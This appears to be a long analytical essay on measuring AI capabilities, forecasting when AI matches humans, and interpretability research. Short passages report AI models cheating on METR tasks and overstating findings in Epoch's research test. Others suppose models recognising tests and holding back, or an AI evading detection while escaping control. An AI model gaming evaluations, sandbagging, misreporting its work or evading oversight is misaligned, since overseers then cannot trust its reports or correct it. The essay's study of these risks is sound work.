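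Chen and colleagues propose three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is adequate conversation. In a Turing test, people chat by text and judge whether they are talking to a human. In one such experiment in March 2025, they judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. The middle tier includes gold medals in olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. Chen and colleagues say that models have reached both tiers. They do not require the top tier, revolutionary scientific discoveries, because hardly any human reaches it.

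They also answer many objections. To the objection that intelligence needs a body, they reply that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. To the objection that language models do not set their own goals, they reply that the Oracle of Delphi also answered only when asked. Another objection is that models need far more examples than a child does. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays just as well as one who took a year. This last reply works for skills that a model already has, but less well for a job in which the worker has to keep learning.

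In *AI and the human mind*, a reply also published in Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how a human mind works, so when a person behaves intelligently, we have no explanation to rival understanding. But engineers built language models and know their operating principle, which is statistical prediction of the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this principle explains what the models do without appealing to understanding. He says that establishing general intelligence would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully account for.

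The mistake in this reply is to confuse how a model came about with how it works. Knowing that training rewards good predictions does not tell us which processes inside the network produce a correct proof, just as knowing that natural selection rewards survival does not tell us how a brain does arithmetic. Vannacci's condition also seems impossible to meet. If neuroscientists explained all of a woman's thoughts by the firing of her neurons, she would still be intelligent.

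The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better objection in the comments at Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table, with a good reply stored for every possible conversation, could pass any test that people conduct by keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. How a system produces its answers is therefore relevant evidence. He compares this to judging whether a piece of fruit was grown. A glance is enough in a grocery store, unless the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing imitations.

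Whether the intelligence is real matters much less for judging danger. A look-up table that contained working instructions for making a pathogen would be as useful to a terrorist as a brilliant microbiologist. Practical equivalence therefore requires only equal performance. A similar mechanism still matters because it helps us to predict. Human abilities tend to go together, so we can infer something from a medical student's exam results about skills the exam did not cover. Even if Chen and colleagues are right about intelligence, a model that gets the same marks by different means gives us a weaker guide to what else it can do and how it will act in new situations.

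### Scores on tests made for people

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a stricter standard in *A Definition of AGI*, counting a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human abilities based on a century of statistical work on mental tests. They score systems on ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth ten points. The tasks include recalling a story from an earlier session, rotating a shape mentally, and working out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback alone.

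| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models are now old, and their total scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The unevenness of the scores is more informative. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, because its weights do not change as people use it. Developers get around this by giving a model long records to reread. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They may be right, but a model with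 good records could still do a great deal, including harm, just as a forgetful person with excellent notes can.

The total also depends on how one combines the ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that with equal weights a system can earn nine points for speed while remembering nothing from one session to the next. GPT-5's scores add up to 57%, but multiplying them, on the theory that a mind needs all ten abilities, gives zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total could mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing each system with a sample of people on ten faculties separately. A claim that a system had matched humans would then have to specify, for example, whether it beat the median person on all ten or only some.

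The standard of a well-educated adult requires an AI to match such a person across the full range of abilities, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems tested in 2025 do not. Chen's group accepts broad competence with some gaps as AGI, but Hendrycks's group does not. This difference explains much of their disagreement about whether AGI has arrived, and a better test would not resolve it.

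### Long tasks and paid projects

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the software tasks they can finish. To set a task's length, it times skilled people on the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. A horizon of ten hours refers to tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, however long the model spends on them.

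The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) found that it doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025. But METR's estimates for recent models have very wide margins of error. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimated times for the rest.

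Cheating has since made the measurement even harder. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports possible horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how those attempts are scored. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, which is more than two and a half years of progress at one doubling every seven months.

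Software is a small part of the work people do at computers. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, product design, video production and data analysis, mostly from people who had done the work for clients. A typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents received the same instructions and files as the professional, and trained evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

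A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months suggests that AI is improving at more than artificial tests. It doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote jobs, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires dealing with other people, work whose results take time to appear, and some work that their evaluators could not easily check, such as back-end programming. The projects they kept cover 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a large freelance site.

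The two measures also give different results. Even on the least favourable count, GPT-5.6 Sol could finish half of METR's software tasks that take about 11 hours. The later GPT-6 Astra satisfied the evaluators on only about a fifth of freelance projects, although the typical project took no longer than those tasks. A long time horizon in software evidently does not carry over in full to floor plans and animation.

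### Inventing something new

The most relevant ability for a developer worried about self-improving AI is research. The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could discover a training technique as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent such a technique.

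The comparison is demanding, since Epoch chose a human idea that had worked and most research ideas do not. It also involves only one technique. But other experiments had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a Princeton-based team gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars and six days. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, then dropped them based on poor or synthetic data, and left more than half of one budget unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the team read the logs and found support for many of their complaints. When Prime Intellect set agents a research contest with a measurable goal, none of them produced a fundamentally new method either.

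These failures can be consistent with METR's finding that AI has nearly doubled the pace of research inside Anthropic. If AI did a share f of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go 1/(1 − f) times as fast. A speed-up of 1.9 would then require f to be only about 47%. AI could do that share by writing code and running experiments, without contributing any new ideas. The estimate is also imprecise. METR's range, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is about 1.3 to 3.

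OpenAI's own figures similarly show that AI does some parts of research much better than others. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In a breakdown by kind of work, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

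### Why the results disagree

AI's abilities are much more uneven than a person's, a pattern that researchers call jagged intelligence. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranks eighteen Vietnamese school exams by how well human candidates did and then by how well each AI model did. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.04, or practically zero. People did worst on the 2025 mathematics exam, averaging 4.78 out of 10, but the model got a perfect score. With only eighteen exams, a correlation must reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a modest link could exist, but examiners cannot assume that what is hard for people is hard for AI.

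Another reason is that some tests measure the best a model can do, while others measure its reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. In every family, these models could find a right answer at least once in four attempts, so they had the ability but did not use it consistently.

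The exam exaggerates how often models fail at simple things in general, because its writers kept only questions built from ones that some model had already got wrong. It is better evidence that the weakness persists, since Kelly and colleagues published it in the same month that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Vision accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with vision than with text.

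Small error rates matter more as work gets longer. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete four steps without a mistake 89% of the time, twenty steps 54% of the time and a hundred steps only 5% of the time. A model that corrects its own mistakes will do better.

METR's measure is just as sensitive to the standard of success. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate but only 1 hour and 3 minutes at 80%. On METR's curve, the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length. Extending the curve to 99% success would give a horizon of about nine seconds, though that figure is unreliable because one curve is unlikely to hold over so wide a range. Still, a model reported to have a fourteen-hour horizon would fail about one in five tasks that are an hour long, so an employer would need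 to check its work even on those.

The software around a model can also change its score, so a low score may only mean that the testers used the model badly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar logic puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test environment, which discards the model's reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise earlier steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the official environment. The official figure is fairer for comparing models, but a developer who wants to know what people might do with a model needs the higher one.

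Finally, researchers can test only what they can score. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell emphasises this in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. Companies advertise results on benchmarks, fixed collections of test questions, but a job is more than a set of separate tasks. A radiologist must also connect those tasks and adapt when circumstances change. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, but ten years later there was a shortage of them. As Pachocki noted, training also improves easily measured abilities fastest. For example, software can check every step of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but can't confirm that a research question is worth asking.

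Mitchell adds that models can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. In 2018 researchers reported that a network had learned to recognise malignant skin lesions partly by the ruler in the photograph, because doctors tended to measure the lesions that worried them. A model may also have seen the test questions in training. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. People who write tests for humans also assume that the candidate has not memorised a large part of the internet.

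She concludes that benchmark performance rarely predicts what AI can do in the real world. That was fair for the older, exam-like tests, but the Remote Labor Index meets several of her objections. It uses whole projects, keeps 230 of the 240 private and relies on human judges. Scores on it have risen very fast. Some of her examples are also out of date. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that irrelevant details, such as a remark that five kiwis were smaller than average, could make models miscount the fruit, but by November 2026 most of the failures in *Humanity's First Exam* were visual. Her point about jobs has held up better, since none of these tests measures how an AI system performs over a year of employment.

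### From scores to danger

An average score is a poor guide to danger because catastrophe might require only a few abilities. Imagine two models that both average 60% on ten abilities. One scores 60% on each, while the other scores 100% on six and zero on four. If designing a pathogen takes excellent knowledge of biology and excellent planning, only the second model might be able to do it. Pachocki's warning that AI only has to surpass enough human abilities to be dangerous applies to this model. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that "Pandemic AI", able to create a virus that could cause a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", able to attack critical infrastructure, could arrive before AGI.

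GPT-5.6 Sol achieved a small fraction of the human gain in Epoch's test and did poorly in the official ARC-AGI-3 environment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) nevertheless treats it as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, though not in AI self-improvement. A regulator who relied on the model's weakest results would have overlooked the abilities that OpenAI thought needed safeguards.

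Unreliability gives little protection when failure has few consequences. An employer needs an AI system to succeed nearly every time, but a hacker may need it to succeed only once. If an attack works 5% of the time and the hacker can try it a hundred times unnoticed, the chance of at least one success is more than 99%. The best result in many tries is therefore a better measure of the danger from hacking than reliability is. Reliability matters more when each failure is a serious setback. Someone making a biological weapon may lose months to a failed experiment, and an AI system trying to escape its developer's control might have to avoid detection every time.

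In the break-even condition, p is the chance that the next system has abilities that could lead to catastrophe. Raising p from 10% to 50% requires evidence that is nine times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is not. Scores for general ability rarely provide evidence that strong. If a high score on the Remote Labor Index were one and a half times as likely for a dangerous system, it would raise p from 10% to only about 14%. Tests of hacking or virology can change p much more because they directly measure abilities that could lead to catastrophe.

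Success on a test is also more informative than failure. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may have lacked the right tools, been unlucky, or recognised the test and held back. Its successor will probably be better in any case. Tests can therefore raise a low estimate of p more easily than they can lower a high one.

How much these tests narrow p depends on what counts as dangerous. If meaningful help with a known biological weapon is enough, p for Anthropic's next leading model is already close to 1, because the company judged that Mythos 5.1 could give such help. The dispute is then about h, the chance that catastrophe follows, which depends on safeguards and on how many people would try. If a dangerous system is instead one that could carry out AI research without people, the evidence is much less decisive. Someone impressed by METR's speed-up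 could put p for the next model at 50%, and someone impressed by Epoch's test could put it at 10%. No published test would show either to be wrong.

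## Forecasts of when AI will match people

A test measures what a model can do today. To forecast when AI will match people, a forecaster must also judge how fast its abilities will grow and decide what counts as a match. Forecasters disagree about both, and their dates for similar-sounding events range from 2027 to 2116.

### Asking experts and forecasters

The simplest forecasting method is to ask AI researchers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 about when machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and 2050 among the most-cited AI authors. In a poll at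 a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of respondents thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never".

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the team's survey the year before. But when the team asked about every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2116.

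Sarma and colleagues explain this 69-year gap by saying that automating all labour also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. Because an occupation is a set of tasks, the two questions were nearly the same, yet researchers answered them very differently. Such a survey shows how opinion is moving and that few experts rule out an early date, but its median is not a reliable estimate of when AI will match people.

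A 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked about methods rather than dates, and 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence. This is evidence against the view that larger models will be enough. It is still compatible with an early date if researchers find the missing ideas soon, and developers' methods have changed a good deal since the survey.

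Forecasting panels often include superforecasters, who may know little about AI. In the 2022 tournament that also asked about extinction, they gave about a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed. Three months later, after ChatGPT came out, the forecasting team Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares these figures and warns that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects or distant dates.

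The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly polls AI scientists, economists and superforecasters. In its February 2026 round, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's summary gave a misleading picture of the full results, though Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Even if the summary was accurate, ForecastBench tests only one narrow ability, so a date for it would be weak evidence about when AI will reach human level.

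### Extending a trend

Other forecasters extend a measured trend to a chosen threshold. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, the length of software task it can finish on half its attempts, at 14.5 hours. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months over the longer run, but more recently they have grown about tenfold a year, doubling every three to four months. At the faster pace they would reach a month of full-time work in early 2027 and a year in spring 2028; at the slower pace, they would do so in early 2028 and spring 2030. Changing either the pace or the threshold can therefore move the date by one or two years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress;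 Everyone's Misreading It* similarly criticized readers who thought the trend showed that AI would replace most office workers within five years.

A straight trend line also assumes that the pace of progress will not change. If AI helps improve AI, progress may speed up. Suppose matching people would take another ten years at the old pace. At 1.3 times that pace it would take 7.7 years, and at 1.9 times it would take 5.3. If the pace started at 1.9 times and doubled every year, it would take 2.2 years. Progress could also slow again if good ideas become harder to find or experiments need more chips than a company has. Such models are useful for turning an assumption about the speedup into a date, but nobody has observed the speedup for long enough to know how fast it grows.

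The best-known model of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote a widely read scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In August 2026, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. METR then published figures that implied a speed-up of about 1.7 at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reran the model and kept only the simulated histories that matched this figure. In the median remaining history, AI could replace the best human AI researchers by February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because the speed-up then grew less abruptly.

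Discarding the histories that don't fit what happened is the right procedure if the model is sound. But if the model made what happened look very unlikely, that is also a reason to doubt it, and Lifland and colleagues could not reach firm conclusions about where theirs had gone wrong. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

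### The dates given in November 2026

Many people moved their forecasts earlier because of METR's figures. Lifland and colleagues forecast two events, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development very much. The first is the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The second is the arrival of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz judges the first event a little less likely than not to happen in 2027, and worries that some people are overreacting.

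The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he changed his mind, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. His estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), an episode of Patel's podcast, include one for an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress as AI improves itself.

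| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
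| Erdil | Intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Erdil's 2040 forecast is for machines that can do everyone's work, while the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast is for AI that can replace researchers, which could arrive much earlier. Comparing the two dates therefore exaggerates their disagreement. The fairest comparison is between their forecasts for AI that beats experts. Erdil gives roughly a 20% chance of this by the end of 2028, while Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance by the end of 2027.

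### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Most of the earliest forecast dates depend on how much AI is already helping to build new AI. The easiest figures to collect on this are the least reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as they had a few years before, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must still have more than doubled each researcher's total output, but some of his colleagues disagree.

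Anthropic's staff believe the effect is much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, with good reason. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the results of a 2025 METR experiment in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. They thought AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. AI tools are far better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but programmers may be no better at judging their own speed.

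Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would overstate how much faster models improve, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and that does not increase when researchers work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if the whole staff worked four times as fast, AI progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast.

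METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* avoided some of these problems by measuring how fast the models themselves had improved. Its researchers spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff. They found that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. That gives the figure of 1.7 for the speed-up due to AI, since 80% of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's broader range for the overall speed-up, which runs from 1.3 to 3.

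Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several weaknesses that METR identified in its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. His defence is reasonable, but without that evidence outsiders must take the 80% figure largely on trust.

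Faster AI progress may have causes other than AI assistance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance were important in late 2025. The cause matters for forecasts because the gains from a new training method may run out, whereas a better AI assistant can help build an even better one.

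Google DeepMind's figures are compatible with some acceleration of its AI research, but they don't support a doubling. In October 2026 the company reported no significant overall acceleration, after surveying 12 senior staff and tracking an index of 92 tests. AI wrote more than 75% of its code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's input. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, and the difference was not statistically significant. The newer rate is still about 1.3 times the older one, which matches the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, and six months of data are too few to tell a modest speed-up from none. The company attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more investment and computing power.

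The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He may have been thinking of models newer than the one in the October report. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a published index, and the head of a company trying to catch up with its rivals has reason to make it sound as advanced as them.

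People with inside knowledge also disagree about how soon AI will improve itself. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that the industry is "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement. Most of the researchers interviewed for a report by the firm Gladstone AI, including some at Google DeepMind, expected such self-improvement within three to twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. But Pichai is talking about AI that improves itself with no human help, and the researchers may have meant only its beginnings.

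### An early and a late forecast compared

To see how much it matters whether Lifland and colleagues or Erdil are right, we can start with Lifland and colleagues' forecast. The middle of their range is a 50% chance that AI beats top experts by the end of 2027, about a year away. If the chance stays at 50% for each later year in which this hasn't yet happened, the chance of it happening within three years is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

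Erdil gives a 20% chance within two years and a 50% chance by 2040. These figures concern different events, but treating them as the same event gives a rough late forecast. If the yearly chance is constant between those two dates, the third year adds about three percentage points, for a total of 23% within three years. Using only his 2040 median and a constant yearly chance would give about 14% within three years, which is misleadingly low.

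A government considering three years of stronger safeguards can use the break-even condition, with p as the chance that such an AI arrives in that time. We keep h, the chance that it then causes catastrophe, at 5% and assume the safeguards remove half of that risk. The safeguards are then justified if their downsides are less than 0.88 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.2% of the loss from catastrophe on the early forecast, or 0.6% on the late one. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the limits are about 175 million and 46 million lives. The choice of forecast matters only for safeguards whose downsides fall between these limits.

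The limits differ by a factor of about four. If the safeguards removed only 5% of the risk instead of half, both limits would fall by a factor of ten. It would therefore be more useful for a government to find out whether its safeguards work than to settle the argument between Erdil and the AI Futures Project. If danger comes from weaker systems that already exist, p is close to 1 on both forecasts and the two limits are nearly equal.

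The date matters more when a government has to choose what kind of precaution to take. An inspectorate that takes two years to set up has a 75% chance of coming too late under the early forecast, but only a 20% chance under the late one. Someone who believes the early forecast should put more effort into measures that work within months, such as tighter security at AI companies, even if slower measures would eventually protect people better.

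### How good the forecasters have been

Forecasters have done reasonably well with events that are close and clearly defined. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasts in one exercise were reasonably accurate across the benchmarks, with one main exception. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking, was 20 percentage points too low. Some participants had ignored the existing trend, and others had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an older survey in which AI experts had predicted when AI would reach particular milestones, such as playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Their dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, mostly by small margins.

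These results justify some confidence in forecasts of benchmark scores a year or two ahead, but much less in forecasts of when AI will reach human level, which require judging how far today's tests are from covering everything a person can do. Müller and Bostrom noted that people tended to predict that human-level AI was about 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction. The November dates break that pattern, which suggests that forecasters are now responding to evidence, though perhaps too strongly.

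The AI Futures Project has a mixed forecasting record. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the project's scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), they considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, although their median dates were later. A year later, FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed the most conservative original estimate, wrote that many of the scenario's predictions about companies and the US government seemed "scarily close" to reality.

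The group's dates have been much less steady. By the end of 2025, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his forecast to around 2030, and the group's model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. By April 2026, his median for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027.

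The group's three-year move, prompted mainly by one report about one company, suggests that its earlier forecasts were too confident, although good forecasters do change their minds when they get new evidence, and the group has published its reasons each time. The speed-up also suggests overconfidence, because the group's most aggressive model gave it less than a 4% chance. A well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes be that surprised, but a rival model that had given it a 20% chance would now be favoured by at least five to one.

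The November forecasts may also be overconfident, in either direction. The record isn't a good basis for choosing between 23% and 88%, though it does make a figure near zero hard to defend. Lifland and colleagues' forecast can be tested soon. It will look badly wrong if companies still need their human researchers at the end of 2028 and nobody has deliberately slowed development. Erdil's 20% will be much harder to judge, because either outcome would be consistent with a one-in-five chance.

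## Laboratory studies of how well AI models are understood

Both sides of the argument about recklessness tend to assume that nobody understands AI models. Laboratory research shows how far this is true and how fast it is changing. The speed of that change helps us estimate r, the share of the risk that waiting removes.

### Amodei's deadline

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how very powerful AI systems work. He thought such systems, equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but Amodei's own forecast was more cautious. He was confident that the field would reach that goal within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, so by his dates the powerful systems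 could easily arrive before interpretability could reliably detect most of their problems.

Researchers already knew too much to be called "totally ignorant," but that is a low standard. The 2027 goal is more demanding, and it is hard to tell whether anyone has reached it. We can't confirm that a method detects most of a model's problems without knowing how many there are, and nobody has that count for a real model.

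Anthropic has at most a year left to meet its goal of detecting most problems in its models, and will probably miss it. In *Teaching Claude why* (2026), the company conceded that its audits could not yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's researchers have shifted from trying to understand models fully to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Detecting most problems may not require full understanding, so this shift doesn't mean they have given up on the goal.

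### How researchers find concepts inside a model

Researchers first hoped that each neuron, the basic calculating unit of a network, would represent one concept. Some neurons in image models did, such as one that responded to cars and drew on others that responded to wheels. But most neurons in language models seemed to respond to unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents concepts by combinations of neurons and can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this example represents no more concepts than it has neurons, but a thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs.

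Researchers use the word "feature" for a combination of neurons that matches a recognisable concept. To find features, they train a small extra network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert the activity of many neurons into a short list of active features and then rebuild the original activity from that list. Because the list must be short, the network has to pick out recurring patterns. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so this was probably at most 3% of the total.

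Researchers can also strengthen a feature and observe how the model's output changes. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This showed that the feature influenced what the model wrote and was not only correlated with it.

Later work was less encouraging. Teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could also be active on text with no logical connection to religion. When researchers used the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did at least as well.

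### Tracing one answer

A list of features does not explain how a model reaches an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as follows:

1. They trained a replacement model, which imitates the original but uses 30 million features in place of its neurons.
2. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them.
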